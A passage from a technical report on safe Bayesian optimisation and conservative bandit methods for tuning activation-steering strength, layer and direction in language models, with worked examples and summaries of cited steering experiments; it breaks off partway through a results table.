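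All the versions that work from a list of settings become slow when there are many parameters. Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit at about three. These versions can therefore search over strength and layer, but not over all directions in a space of thousands of dimensions.

### Allowing some unsafe trials

SafeOpt tries to avoid every unsafe trial, which is why it needs such strong assumptions about the function. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop those assumptions and let the developer choose a rate of unsafe trials, α, that must be above zero. Online conformal prediction is a technique that widens or narrows a margin of error according to how often earlier predictions failed. Here it adjusts β after every trial through a running total v:

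v_{t+1} = v_t + η(err_t − α′)

The term err_t is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets how fast the total v changes, and α′ is a target slightly stricter than α. The algorithm sets β so that a fraction v of a normal distribution lies within β standard deviations of the mean. For example, v = 0.9 gives β = 1.64. If v is 1 or more, β is infinite and the algorithm may use only the starting settings.

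For example, with 100 trials, α = 10%, η = 1 and a starting total of 0.9, α′ is about 0.09. If the first trial is unsafe, v rises to 1.81 and the search must use its starting settings for the next ten trials. If the first ten trials are all safe, v falls almost to zero, and the search may then try any setting whose estimated mean is above the threshold. For any function, at most ten of the 100 trials will be unsafe.

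This proof assumes that the developer can tell without error whether each trial was safe. A second version allows for noisy measurements by being more cautious, and it keeps the violation rate below α with a chosen probability. Steering needs this second version because every score comes from a sample of answers. The method counts a slight loss of fluency and a dangerous answer as one violation each, so it suits only constraints whose violations are all fairly minor. The guarantee covers the trials but not the setting that the search recommends at the end.

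### What LoSBO would need for steering

Fiedler and colleagues' version of SafeOpt, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), checks safety using only the slope limit L and the noise limit E. If both limits are correct, no trial is ever unsafe, which is a stronger guarantee than safety with high probability. However, there is no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would explore badly on some unusual functions, though they saw no such case in their experiments.

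A hard limit on the error makes sense for a physical sensor but not for scores from sampled text. Suppose fluency is graded from 0 to 2, the unsteered model's expected grade is 1.9, and the developer will accept a loss of 0.5, so the threshold is 1.4. Fifty answers could all get a 0 or all get a 2 by luck, whatever the expected grade is. Averaging makes this extremely unlikely but not impossible, so without further assumptions the only safe value for E is the full width of the scale, 2. Even a perfect average of 2 then shows only that the expected grade is at least 0, which is below the threshold, so LoSBO can never certify a new setting.

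A natural fix is to replace the hard limit with one that holds with high probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent grades between 0 and 2 exceeds its expected value by more than E with probability at most exp(−nE²/2). To keep the total probability of failure over 40 trials to 5%, E must be 0.52 with 50 answers per trial, or 0.18 with 400. Fifty answers are too few because E is then larger than the tolerance of 0.5, so even a trial that shows no loss can't be accepted. With 400 answers, a trial that shows no loss leaves 0.32 points of the tolerance to allow for the slope.

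In Louapre's experiment, fluency fell by an average of about 0.3 points per unit of strength between strengths 5 and 8.5. L has to cover the steepest part of the curve, so suppose it is 0.6. Each trial that shows no loss then extends the safe range by about 0.5. The search would need about eight trials, or 3,200 graded answers, just to reach strength 5, where the vector began to have a noticeable effect. Nobody appears to have tried such a search, though an automatic judge would make it practical. The calculation assumes that the developer already knows the unsteered score accurately, that the grades are independent and that 0.6 is steep enough.

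A setting just above the threshold will often produce measurements below it, which an operator may mistake for a safety failure. To prevent these false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to as much as twice the noise limit, and did so in their own experiments. Here, doubling E to 0.37 would leave only 0.13 points for the slope, and each step would shrink to about 0.2.

### Trials on a test bench and trials on users

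SafeOpt limits which settings the search may try, whereas ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation can test settings that violate a constraint as long as its final choice satisfies it. Bottero and colleagues describe one ordinary method that combines the usual formula for choosing trials with the probability that a setting meets the constraint. This steers the search away from settings likely to violate the constraint but does not forbid them.

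The kind of search a steering developer needs depends on where the steered outputs go. On an offline test bench, the model answers stored prompts, a second model grades the answers, and nobody has to see them. A strength that produces "E E E E" wastes some computing time but shows where the model breaks down. In the two-peak example, a constrained search could test strength 3.5 directly and find the gain of +10. SafeOpt would miss that gain because it avoids trials that could break the safety limit, even though those trials would be harmless offline.

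Trials can do harm even on a test bench. Human graders may have to read abusive or disturbing text, and a model with access to real files, email or payments can do damage during a test. In these cases, and whenever a trial runs on real users, a limit on every trial can be justified. Fiedler and colleagues also list less strict methods for when a single failure is tolerable. For example, conservative bandits start from a default strategy and explore alternatives carefully, and crash-aware optimisation accepts a few failed runs to learn faster.

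SafeOpt also protects live users less than the phrase "every trial is safe" suggests, because its guarantee covers only the expected score at each setting. In the drone experiments, each trial was one flight and the measurements had little noise, so a good expected score meant that the flight would almost certainly go well. A steering trial consists of many separate answers, and their average score can be well above the threshold even when one user receives gibberish or harmful advice.

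A developer could combine the two kinds of search, using constrained optimisation on the test bench to find a few good settings and a SafeOpt-style rule to introduce them to real users. The settings from the bench would serve as starting points, so the search would not have to cross an unsafe gap between them. But SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if its starting points are safe. If real users ask different questions from the ones on the bench, even the first live trial could be unsafe.

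## Using the unsteered model as the safety threshold

"At least as good as doing nothing" can mean two rules. Under the *no-worse rule*, a setting passes if its gain is at least −ε, where ε is the tolerance. Under the *better-than rule*, it passes only if its gain is above zero. In both cases, the developer compares the lower confidence bound on the gain with the limit. In drug trials, these rules are called non-inferiority and superiority.

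With enough trials, a developer can establish that an intervention with no effect has a gain close to zero, so it passes the no-worse rule for any positive tolerance. It should almost never pass the better-than rule. If a setting has an estimated gain of +1 and a standard deviation of 1, its lower bound with β = 2 is −1. A developer with a tolerance of 2 may therefore keep trying it but has no grounds yet for adopting it.

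The no-worse rule suits trials and side effects, where the aim is to limit damage. The better-than rule suits the target behaviour when the developer decides whether to adopt a vector. For example, a vector meant to stop a model refusing harmless requests should make it refuse fewer of them than the unsteered model does, and should lower its arithmetic score by at most ε. Requiring a gain in arithmetic too would reject nearly every vector, since there is no reason to expect this kind of steering to improve arithmetic. If the developer applied only the no-worse rule to refusals, it would accept vectors that achieve nothing and may still have unmeasured side effects.

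### Scoring both models on the same inputs

To estimate a gain, the developer can give the two models separate prompts or the same ones. Suppose the steered model's score varies from prompt to prompt with standard deviation w, the unsteered model's with standard deviation u, and the two scores on the same prompt have correlation ρ. With n shared prompts, the variance of the estimated gain is

(w² + u² − 2ρwu) / n

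With n separate prompts for each model, the last term disappears. Pairing therefore reduces the variance whenever ρ is positive. If w and u are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves it. A correlation of 0.8 cuts it to a fifth, so 50 shared prompts give the same variance as 250 separate prompts for each model.

The two models' scores are positively correlated when some prompts are harder than others for both models. Random sampling and coarse grades weaken the correlation, and averaging several answers per prompt strengthens it. The correlation can also be negative, for example when a vector that reduces refusals raises the score on harmless requests that the unsteered model refused and lowers it on dangerous requests that the unsteered model was right to refuse. Pairing then makes the estimate noisier, but it still shows the developer which prompts the steered model does worse on.

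A developer who has graded many thousands of unsteered answers may know the unsteered model's average score almost exactly. Subtracting this known average from the steered score leaves a variance of w²/n. If w = u, pairing beats this only when ρ is above 0.5. The best estimate subtracts the known average and also ρ times the amount by which the unsteered model beat that average on these prompts. Its variance is w²(1 − ρ²)/n, which is never worse than either alternative. This works only if the known average comes from the same kind of prompts as the test prompts.

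Each trial should also use fresh prompts and fresh unsteered answers, because the Gaussian process formulas assume that errors are independent from one trial to the next. If the developer reuses one graded batch of unsteered answers throughout, and that batch happens to score a point too low, every measured gain will be a point too high. More trials will shrink σ(x) without correcting this error.

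### Why a threshold of zero stops the search

The obvious safety threshold for trials is a gain of zero, so that no trial is worse than doing nothing. But a search that starts from the unsteered model can't get going with this threshold. At strength 0 the gain is exactly 0. If the developer has no prior reason to expect steering to help or harm, the estimated gain at every other strength is also 0, and the lower bound is

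0 − βσ(x)

This is negative wherever σ(x) is above zero, which is everywhere except at strength 0, so the safe set contains only the unsteered model. Testing that model again adds no information, so the bounds never change. Using a Lipschitz constant doesn't help, since 0 − L × distance is also negative at any distance above zero. Berkenkamp and colleagues noticed the same problem when tuning their drone. They could choose any threshold except the initial controller's performance, because then no nearby setting would count as safe.

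What is missing is slack, a gap between the starting point's score and the threshold. With a tolerance of ε, a strength x passes before any trials if βσ(x) ≤ ε. In the worked example, where a = 10 and ℓ = 1, the standard deviation is 10√(1 − e^(−x²)), which is close to 10x for small x. The first limit is therefore roughly εℓ/(βa), and the exact values are:

| Tolerance ε (points out of 100) | Highest strength allowed at first, β = 2 |
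|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 20 | no limit |

With a tolerance of 2 points, the search can begin at a strength of 0.10, half the limit that the Lipschitz constant of 10 gave earlier. The limit is lower because the kernel and β = 2 together allow for slopes of up to 20 points per unit of strength near zero. Using the formula for a valid β, with B = 1, lowers the starting limit further, to about 0.06.

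Progress from there is slow because the noise in one trial (a standard deviation of 2) is larger than any plausible effect at such a low strength. To raise the limit to 0.20, the developer needs twelve trials at 0.10 if they average no gain, or six if they average +0.5.

As the last row of the table shows, once ε reaches βa, every setting passes before the first trial, and the safety check has no effect until bad results come in. A much smaller tolerance can have the same effect if the developer underestimates a. When ε is below βa, the search stays local. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* for Gaussian processes with a prior mean of zero and the usual kernels. In their example, with a threshold of zero and β = 2, no point more than about 4.5 length scales from the ten measurements could pass, and the search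 covered a shorter distance than that.

### Ways to create slack

The simplest remedy is to allow a tolerance, although some trials may then actually be worse than doing nothing. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, varied the tolerance in a simulated chemical reaction and in a film recommendation task. As it rose, their method returned to the baseline less often and found better settings. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes the same trade-off in hardware tuning, where a stricter threshold or a wider confidence band reduces violations but usually requires more trials. The developer should set the tolerance according to how much loss users can accept. If that tolerance is too small for the search to start, the developer needs better information, because raising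 the tolerance until the search can start would defeat its purpose.

Offline data is one source of information. Li and colleagues fit a single Gaussian process to two related tasks, so that plentiful results from one can support safety estimates in the other. For steering, the two tasks could be measuring the gain on a test bench and the gain with real users (the live gain). Suppose bench trials have measured the gain at some high strength almost exactly, and the correlation between bench and live gains is 0.95. With a = 10, the live gain at that strength has a standard deviation of about 3.1. A bench gain of 7 then gives a lower bound of +0.4 on the live gain, which passes even a threshold of zero. If the correlation is only 0.8, the standard deviation is 6 and the bench gain has to reach 15 to pass the same threshold.

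The method therefore depends on the correlation, which the developer must estimate or assume before there is much live data. Transfer looks easy in Li and colleagues' illustration because the two functions share a main term and differ only by a small correction. Results from real users may differ from test-bench results by much more.

The developer could also create slack with an informative prior, one that starts with a positive estimated gain instead of zero. But to pass a threshold of zero in the worked example, the prior would have to predict a rise of more than 20 points per unit of strength near the start. The first trials would then count as safe only because the developer had assumed a large benefit.

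Prior knowledge about the shape of the curve is easier to defend. For example, Taimeskhanov and colleagues' quadratic result for cross-entropy means that the curve is flat at strength 0 in a perfectly trained model. Adding this zero slope to the worked example raises the first limit from 0.10 to 0.39, with the same tolerance of 2. It doesn't make a threshold of zero workable, and there is no similar result for most other side effects. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a related approach for robots, in which an inaccurate model of the system supplies the prior and the Gaussian process accounts for its errors.

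Finally, the developer may already know a setting that is better than the unsteered model. Its gain then provides the slack even at a threshold of zero, but only for nearby settings. Someone must first have established that gain safely, usually offline.

### Tolerances that add up

Developers usually change a model more than once. Suppose each change may lower a side-effect score by up to 2 points, and the changed model becomes the baseline for the next test. After ten changes, the model can score 20 points below the original, even though every change passed the no-worse rule. With a relative tolerance of 10% per change, ten changes could leave only 35% of the original score.

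The confidence bound makes a large loss from a single change unlikely, but smaller losses can still add up. If each estimated gain has a standard deviation of 0.5 and β = 2, a change passes when its estimate is −1 or better. A change with a true loss of 2 points passes only about 2% of the time, while one with a true loss of 1 point passes half the time. A developer who keeps proposing changes with 1-point losses will lose about 10 points over ten acceptances. Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where they call it biocreep.

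The remedy is to keep the unsteered model as the reference. If the current model scores 1.5 points below it and the tolerance is 2, the next change may lose at most another half point. The unsteered model is easy to keep as the reference with activation steering, since the developer can switch all the vectors off. With weight edits, the developer has to save a copy of the original weights and continue scoring it.

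Resetting the baseline does no such harm under the better-than rule, because a series of real improvements can't lower the score. For the target behaviour, it is even better to compare each change with the current model. If each change were compared with the unsteered model instead, and the first gained 5 points, a second that lost 4 of them would still count as an improvement.

The limit of 20 points also depends on the developer having tested each change with the earlier ones in place. If ten vectors each pass alone and the developer then switches them all on together, the separate tests give no limit on the combined loss.

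### Limiting the total loss

So far the tolerance has applied to each setting, but *conservative bandits* limit the total loss over time. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards and learns only the reward of the option chosen. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) add a default option and require the total expected reward to stay above a fixed share of what the default would have earned. Their example is a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time.

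With a 10% allowance, the company can track a budget equal to its total reward so far minus 90% of what the default would have earned. If the default is worth 1 per round, each default round adds 0.1 to the budget and each worthless trial removes 0.9. After 900 default rounds the budget is 90, enough for 100 worthless trials. After those trials, the total reward is 900 over 1,000 rounds, which is the minimum allowed.

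The company can try new options before it has saved up the whole budget. In each round, Wu and colleagues' algorithm picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound and calculates a pessimistic estimate of the budget after trying it. It tries the option if that estimate is not negative and otherwise uses the default. Wu and colleagues prove that this loses much less reward than saving first, and that no algorithm could do much better in the worst case. The extra reward lost to caution is inversely proportional to the allowance. With an allowance of 0.1% over 1,000 rounds, the whole budget covers one trial that earns no reward, so a tolerance close to zero nearly stops exploration here too.

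This approach needs neither a kernel nor a safe path from one setting to the next. If rewards can't fall below zero, the largest possible loss from any trial is known in advance. In the earlier example with two peaks, a conservative bandit could build up enough budget and then jump straight to the second peak.

In practice the method can be too cautious, often choosing the default for a very long time, as Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) found in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*. In a simulation, they gave one version the true budget instead of a pessimistic estimate, and it performed almost as well as an unrestricted bandit. Loose confidence bounds therefore caused most of the delay. They tighten the bounds by using the rewards already received, and they consider checking the budget only at set times, such as every few days. Fewer checks allow more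 exploration, but losses between checks can be larger.

### Who pays for the trials

A total budget makes sense for the company's revenue because the company both bears the losses and collects the gains. With steering, 900 users may get the usual answers while another 100 get useless ones, and the first group's answers don't make up for the second group's loss. Good trials also allow bad answers for other users. If one setting is worth 1.2 per round, each use adds 0.3 to the budget, which lets the algorithm give somebody else bad answers later.

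*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to a default whose reward depends on the context, such as the type of customer. The constraint still adds up rewards across all contexts, so a steering search could meet it by doing well on common requests and badly on rare ones. A separate budget for each type of request would prevent this, but rare types would build up their budgets slowly.

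Such a budget is easiest to justify when each loss is small and reversible, and when the same person makes enough requests to share in the benefits. A writing assistant that gives a regular user one clumsy paragraph in ten might qualify, especially if the user has agreed to the experiment and can ask for another answer. But nine good pieces of medical advice can't offset one dangerous one. A total budget is also reasonable for most trials on a test bench.

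*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) offers a stronger guarantee that covers the rewards actually received, not just their expected values. Its algorithm tries a new option only if the total reward would stay above the limit even if that trial earned nothing, so the constraint holds with certainty. The default must have a known reward, or one within a known range that starts above zero. An unsteered model doesn't meet this condition when graders can give any answer a zero. The guarantee also applies only to the total, so it doesn't protect individual users.

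### Limiting the loss in every round

*Stage-wise* constraints are stricter. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) requires the expected reward in every round to reach a fixed share of the baseline's. The first of the 100 worthless trials would break this rule, however many baseline rounds came before it. A safe search with a tolerance of ε for each trial follows the same kind of rule.

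Their algorithm also can't start exploring unless its reward is allowed to fall somewhat below the baseline's. Until it knows enough, it plays a mixture of the baseline action and a small random one, and the size of the permitted drop limits how large the random part may be. In one simulation, the baseline reward was 0.5 and the permitted minimum was 0.4. The early mixtures earned about 0.475, and rewards rose as the algorithm learned. The equivalent in steering is to apply a vector at very low strength. But Moradipari and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in the action, so the results of small changes can be used to predict those of larger ones. Steering at low strength is much less informative if the effects appear abruptly at a higher strength, as they did in Louapre's experiment.

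A small allowance can also require many cautious rounds here. The upper bound on the number of these rounds grows with the inverse fourth power of the allowance, so halving the allowance multiplies the bound by 16. The actual number of rounds may be far lower.

A stage-wise constraint in a clinical trial, like SafeOpt's guarantee, covers only the expected result and not what happens to each patient. Moradipari and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that it prevents harm to any single patient.

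### When the baseline is an estimate

Conservative bandit methods often treat the baseline's reward as known, because a company usually has plenty of data on its current strategy. When the baseline's reward is unknown, Moradipari and colleagues compare the new action's lower bound with the baseline's upper bound. With a 10% allowance, this multiplies their bound on the reward lost to caution by about 3.6. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, having to learn the baseline's reward made fairly little difference.

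For steering, comparing two separate bounds wastes information. Suppose each model's average score has a standard deviation of 1 point and β = 2. With separate bounds, the steered model must appear at least 4 points better before the developer can conclude that it is better. A single bound on the difference reduces this margin to 2.8 points, or to 1.3 if the models are run on the same inputs and their averages have a correlation of 0.8. Estimating the difference directly is therefore better whenever the developer can run both models on the same inputs.

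In medicine, researchers usually can't observe how a patient who receives the new treatment would have done on the standard one. Avery and colleagues designed their method for such cases. They train a predictor on part of the baseline's past data and use the rest to measure how far its predictions fall short. From these errors they calculate an upper bound that the baseline's outcome should exceed only rarely, say 1% of the time. The new treatment's result, plus the tolerance, must reach that bound. The search uses Zhang and colleagues' method, which permits a chosen rate of violations. If the total rate may be 5%, the search must keep the violations it can detect to about 4%, leaving room for errors in the baseline estimate. With four estimated baselines, each with a 1% error rate, only about 1% remains for detectable violations.

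The detected violations stayed below the permitted rate in both main tests, and only a few were real, so the method was more cautious than necessary. The film test had only five users. The guarantee also requires that the past data resemble the new cases or that the developer reweight the data correctly. For example, if the data come from one hospital and the trial takes place at another with older patients, the older patients in the data must count for more.

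Most of this difficulty disappears with a language model, because the developer can generate the unsteered answer in the background while the user reads the steered one, then grade both. But this works fully only for the first reply. The user's next message depends on the answer they saw, so the developer can't observe how the whole conversation would have gone without steering. For outcomes such as whether the user eventually solved their problem, the developer must either estimate the baseline, as Avery and colleagues do, or randomly assign whole conversations to the two models and give up the paired comparison.

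## Whether a Gaussian process can model steering settings

A Gaussian process predicts the gain at an untried setting from the gains at similar ones, which works only if similar settings have similar gains. In steering, whether they do depends on what the developer varies. Strength is a single number that starts at zero, layers are separate steps of computation, and a direction is a list of thousands of numbers.

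### Strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, in their simplified transformer, most tokens become more likely as steering strength increases, reach a peak and then become less likely. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens that belong to it. The total probability of the concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The researchers also prove that in ordinary transformers, at extreme strengths, the steering vector outweighs the rest of the residual stream and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

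They tested these predictions on eleven language models. At each steering strength they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and a judging model decided whether the concept was present. The share of answers with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some of the exceptions, the model had begun to produce punctuation instead of words.

An S-shaped curve is smooth, so a Gaussian process can fit it given trials along its whole length. But a safe search starts with trials only at low strengths, where the curve is nearly flat, and the developer must use these to judge whether the next step is safe. The squared-exponential kernel has the same length scale ℓ everywhere, so a developer who fits ℓ to the flat part will expect the curve to stay flat.

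Suppose steering at strength x lowers a 100-point fluency score by 100 / (1 + e^(15 − 2x)) points. The loss is 0.7 points at strength 5, 27 at strength 7 and 73 at strength 8. The developer has measured the loss at strength 5 precisely, has fitted a length scale of 5, and keeps a = 10 and β = 2 from the earlier example. The lower bound at strength 7 is then −6.9, which is within a tolerance of 10 points, so the search may try that strength. The true loss there is about four times the loss at the bound. With a length scale of 1, the bound would be −19.9 and the rule would block the trial.

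It is unclear how sudden such breakdowns usually are. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, fluency fell rather abruptly between strengths 5 and 10. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters at 22 layers and at strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, and graded 32 answers for each combination. In most combinations, either fewer than four answers were non-fluent or a large majority were. This suggests a sudden breakdown, but they tested no strengths between 5 and 10, so a gradual decline in that range could have produced the same pattern.

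*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible cause. The researchers moved activations along circular paths and measured where the next few layers squeezed neighbouring points together and where they spread them apart. Activations from real text lay in regions of squeezing, called basins, with ridges of spreading between them. On this account, later layers largely correct a small push, while a push that crosses a ridge takes the model into a different behaviour. For example, when the researchers moved Llama 3 8B Instruct's activation for the first token of a response into a "refusal" basin, the model refused to explain why the sky is blue.

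The response to a single prompt may therefore change almost all at once as strength increases. The average over many prompts changes more gradually, because different prompts change at different strengths. The fluency curve above would look the same if each prompt lost all its fluency at its own threshold, with the thresholds spread around 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9. A developer who tests only variations on one request will see fluency fall more steeply than one who tests a broad set of requests.

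This raises the question of whether strength should be the same for every input. Finlayson and colleagues steered English text towards Chinese and compared a tuned fixed strength with one that they chose for each input so as to land in the Chinese basin. The share of next tokens in Chinese was:

| | Wikipedia text | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned fixed strength | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Strength chosen from the basins | 69.1% | 77.9% |
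| Best strength for each input, chosen with hindsight | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The improvement is small on text like that used for tuning and larger on unfamiliar text. A developer could search over such a rule instead of a fixed strength, for example by varying how far to move each activation towards the next basin. But prompts would then tend to switch at the same point on the scale, making the average response steeper and harder to model with a Gaussian process.

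The prior also needs care at high strengths, where a real model produces gibberish. With a prior mean of zero, the estimated gain returns to zero far from any trial, so only the standard deviation a can keep the search away from those strengths. A value of a = 10 is too small when the largest possible loss is 100 points. Raising a to 50 helps, but it lowers the first permitted strength in the earlier example from 0.10 to 0.02 when the tolerance is 2 points. A better prior mean would start at zero and fall at high strengths, based on sweeps of similar vectors on a test bench. Those sweeps would also give the developer a reason to cap the length scale ℓ instead of refitting it to the flat part of the curve.

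### Layer

A developer could treat the layer number as one more coordinate and assume that layer 15 behaves much like layer 14. This is partly justified because the residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next. But each layer also does its own computation, and the developer usually builds a separate vector from each layer's activations, so moving from layer 14 to layer 15 changes both the vector and where it enters the model. To make strengths comparable between layers, the developer should first express each one as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer.

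A kernel for both parts can multiply two factors:

k((α, l), (α′, l′)) = c(α, α′) × r(l, l′)

Here c is the kernel for strength, including the known gain of zero at strength 0, and r is the correlation between two layers, which is 1 when l = l′. The correlation can fall with the distance between layers, or be the same for every pair of different layers if the developer doesn't trust distance as a guide. Learning the exact gain at one layer reduces the standard deviation of the gain at the same strength in another layer by 40% if the correlation is 0.8, but by only 13% if it is 0.5.

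This kernel also reflects the fact that every layer gives the unsteered model at strength 0. A safe search can therefore change layers by returning to zero and raising the strength again in the new layer. This avoids crossing between layers at a useful strength, where the settings between two good ones may be bad. The drawback is that the search has to start over in each layer. In the earlier example, raising the permitted strength from 0.10 to 0.20 took twelve trials, so this first step would take 264 trials with 22 uncorrelated layers.

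It would be cheaper to choose a few promising layers before the search. Hundia and colleagues do this with a measure called the discriminability index, d′. They project the activations of contrasting examples onto the steering vector and calculate

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m and s² are the mean and variance of each group's projections. A large d′ means that the vector separates the two groups cleanly. The calculation uses the activations from which they built the vector, so it needs no steered answers.

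They tried this on five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. The best layer varied with both the behaviour and the model. On multiple-choice questions, searching only the three layers with the highest d′ gave a median of 97% of the improvement from the best layer, using 15 steered runs instead of 110. For free-form answers, the median was between 90% and 100%, depending on how they built the vector. Individual cases could be much worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of multiple-choice answers showing hallucination rose from 36% to 66% with the selected layers, but to 80% with the best one.

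In another case, the selected setting was slightly worse than no steering. Llama chose the sycophantic answer to 86% of the questions unsteered and 82% when steered towards sycophancy. The difference is two questions out of 50, which could easily be chance. Still, the selected layer isn't guaranteed to beat the unsteered model, even when the selection works well on average.

GRACE, a method from Robertson and colleagues, combines a similar shortcut with an automatic search. For each layer, they calculate 500 difference vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts and measure how closely the vectors' directions agree. They keep the 15 layers with the closest agreement and search over layer and strength. They score each combination by averaging two grades from 0 to 100, one for the presence of the concept and one for coherence, over 100 questions.

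The experiments covered 20 concepts on three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and each search ran three times with 50 trials. Restricting the layers reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score itself hardly changed on average. At 100 answers per trial, that is about 550 fewer steered answers per search. But the target was the best score found in the same run, so a search that missed the best region could still reach 95% of its own best score quickly. The restriction also noticeably hurt performance in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by as much as 10.8 points.

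GRACE chooses settings with a tree-structured Parzen estimator rather than a Gaussian process. The estimator divides past trials into a good group and the rest, estimates how the settings are distributed in each group, and proposes a setting that is more typical of the good one. It works well with a mixture of layers and strengths, and it doesn't require neighbouring layers to be alike. However, it doesn't provide a mean and standard deviation for the gain at each setting, so a developer has no lower bound to compare with a threshold. A developer could reuse GRACE's layer selection in a safe search but would have to replace the optimiser.

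Robertson and colleagues also found that, for some concepts, the best direction rotates from one question to another. They call a measure of this rotation *granularity*. Concepts with higher granularity tended to need more trials (a correlation of 0.44) and to reach lower scores (−0.46), so high granularity is a warning sign of a difficult search. A developer might assume a shorter length scale for such concepts, but these correlations are too weak to determine its value.

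### Direction

A steering vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 components. Two random directions in a space of that size are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. Nearly all random directions are therefore about equally far apart, and testing one gives equally little information about almost all the others. Even if the gain were a linear function of the direction and could be measured without noise, the developer would need 4,096 trials to learn it.

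The usual solution is to choose a few vectors in advance and search only over how much of each to add:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_k v_k

The search then has k coefficients to set, but it can't find an improvement that lies outside the combinations of these vectors.

*Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines five vectors at a time and adds the result at nine layers. The vectors represent the Big Five personality traits for reasoning tasks, and fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness for safety tasks. A Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel models the score as a function of the coefficients, each of which can range from −2 to 2. The search begins with 50 trials spread evenly over this range, followed by 350 that the Gaussian process helps choose.

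Each trial uses the same 12 examples, balanced between questions that the unsteered model gets right and questions that it gets wrong. On the questions it gets wrong, the score rises with the log-probability of the right answer, and correcting a mistake typically adds 1 to 3 points. The score falls by 20 if a right answer flips to a wrong one, and by 10 if the right answer's lead over the closest alternative shrinks by more than a small margin. A flip usually triggers both penalties and lowers the score by 30 points, far more than correcting one mistake adds.

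This penalty resembles the no-worse rule but gives much weaker protection, because it applies only after the search has tried a setting and only to the questions in the sample. Suppose a vector spoils 10% of the answers that the unsteered model gets right. If the sample contains six questions that the unsteered model gets right, the chance that the vector spoils none of those answers is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

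The penalties also conflict with the Gaussian process's Matérn kernel, which describes smooth functions, because they make the score jump when an answer changes. A function with a jump has no finite RKHS norm under this kernel, so no choice of B would make the formal confidence bound valid. The log-probability of each possible answer does change smoothly with the coefficients, so a safe version could model these log-probabilities and apply the thresholds afterwards.

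A kernel that measures distance between coefficients also treats equal changes in them as equally large, even when they move the activation by different amounts. For example, if two vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, adding one and subtracting the other moves the activation by only 0.45, while adding both moves it by 1.95. Measuring the distance between the combined vectors would be better. Han and colleagues report that their directions are not independent. For example, the combination that most improved performance on a bias test used less of the fairness vector.

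Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives*, search over features from a sparse autoencoder. They ask a language model to rewrite stories to either follow or violate an instruction, then pick the features that best distinguish the two versions. The search adjusts features from both groups because the two sets turned out to be nearly perpendicular, not opposite. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel models the reward. The reward adds 1 for following the instruction, subtracts 1 for an unwarranted refusal and adds up to 1 for quality, with the base model as judge.

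Zhao and colleagues compared this search with two other ways of editing the same features. Their test used short stories in which a user tries to get round the rules of the setting. Without steering, 34% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers followed the instruction. A fixed edit raised this to 77%, an evolutionary search to 78% and the Gaussian process search to 86%. But after the Gaussian process search, the model answered only 94.6% of ordinary requests, down from 100% before steering. The total reward can easily rise despite such a loss, but a separate threshold on these answers, with a tolerance of 2 points, would have ruled out the edit.

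None of these searches uses a lower confidence bound to restrict which settings it tries. Zhao and colleagues place no limits on the coefficients, although they show that strong edits make the model repetitive or incoherent. In Steer2Adapt, only about one point in 200 of the search range is within a distance of 1 of the unsteered model, so the first 50 trials are mostly far from it. The Eiffel Tower search came closest to the proposed rule because it ranked candidates by a pessimistic estimate, but it didn't use that estimate to rule out risky trials.

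A SafeOpt-style search over five coefficients would also have far too many settings to check one by one, since Steer2Adapt's range contains about 116 million combinations in steps of 0.1. A developer could instead search along one line through the unsteered model at a time, which makes each search one-dimensional and keeps a safe starting point on every line. However, the best combination may not lie on any line the developer tries.

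### When a better average is not a confident gain

Han and colleagues tested their method on nine tasks and three models and report an average improvement of 8.2%. They ran each search five times, so their results also show how much the final vector's performance varies. The last column below subtracts two standard deviations from the average gain, as the lower bound does with β = 2.

| Task and model | Unsteered | Steered, average | Standard deviation | Gain minus two standard deviations |
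|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Llama | 59.11 | 72.25 | 0.40 | +12.3 |
| Logic, Llama | 64.57 | 69.27 | 3.58 | −2.5 |
| Logic, Mistral | 66.90 | 67.89 | 1.51 | −2.0 |
| Logic, Llama, with extra directions | 64.57 | 62.94 | 0.63 | −2.9 |

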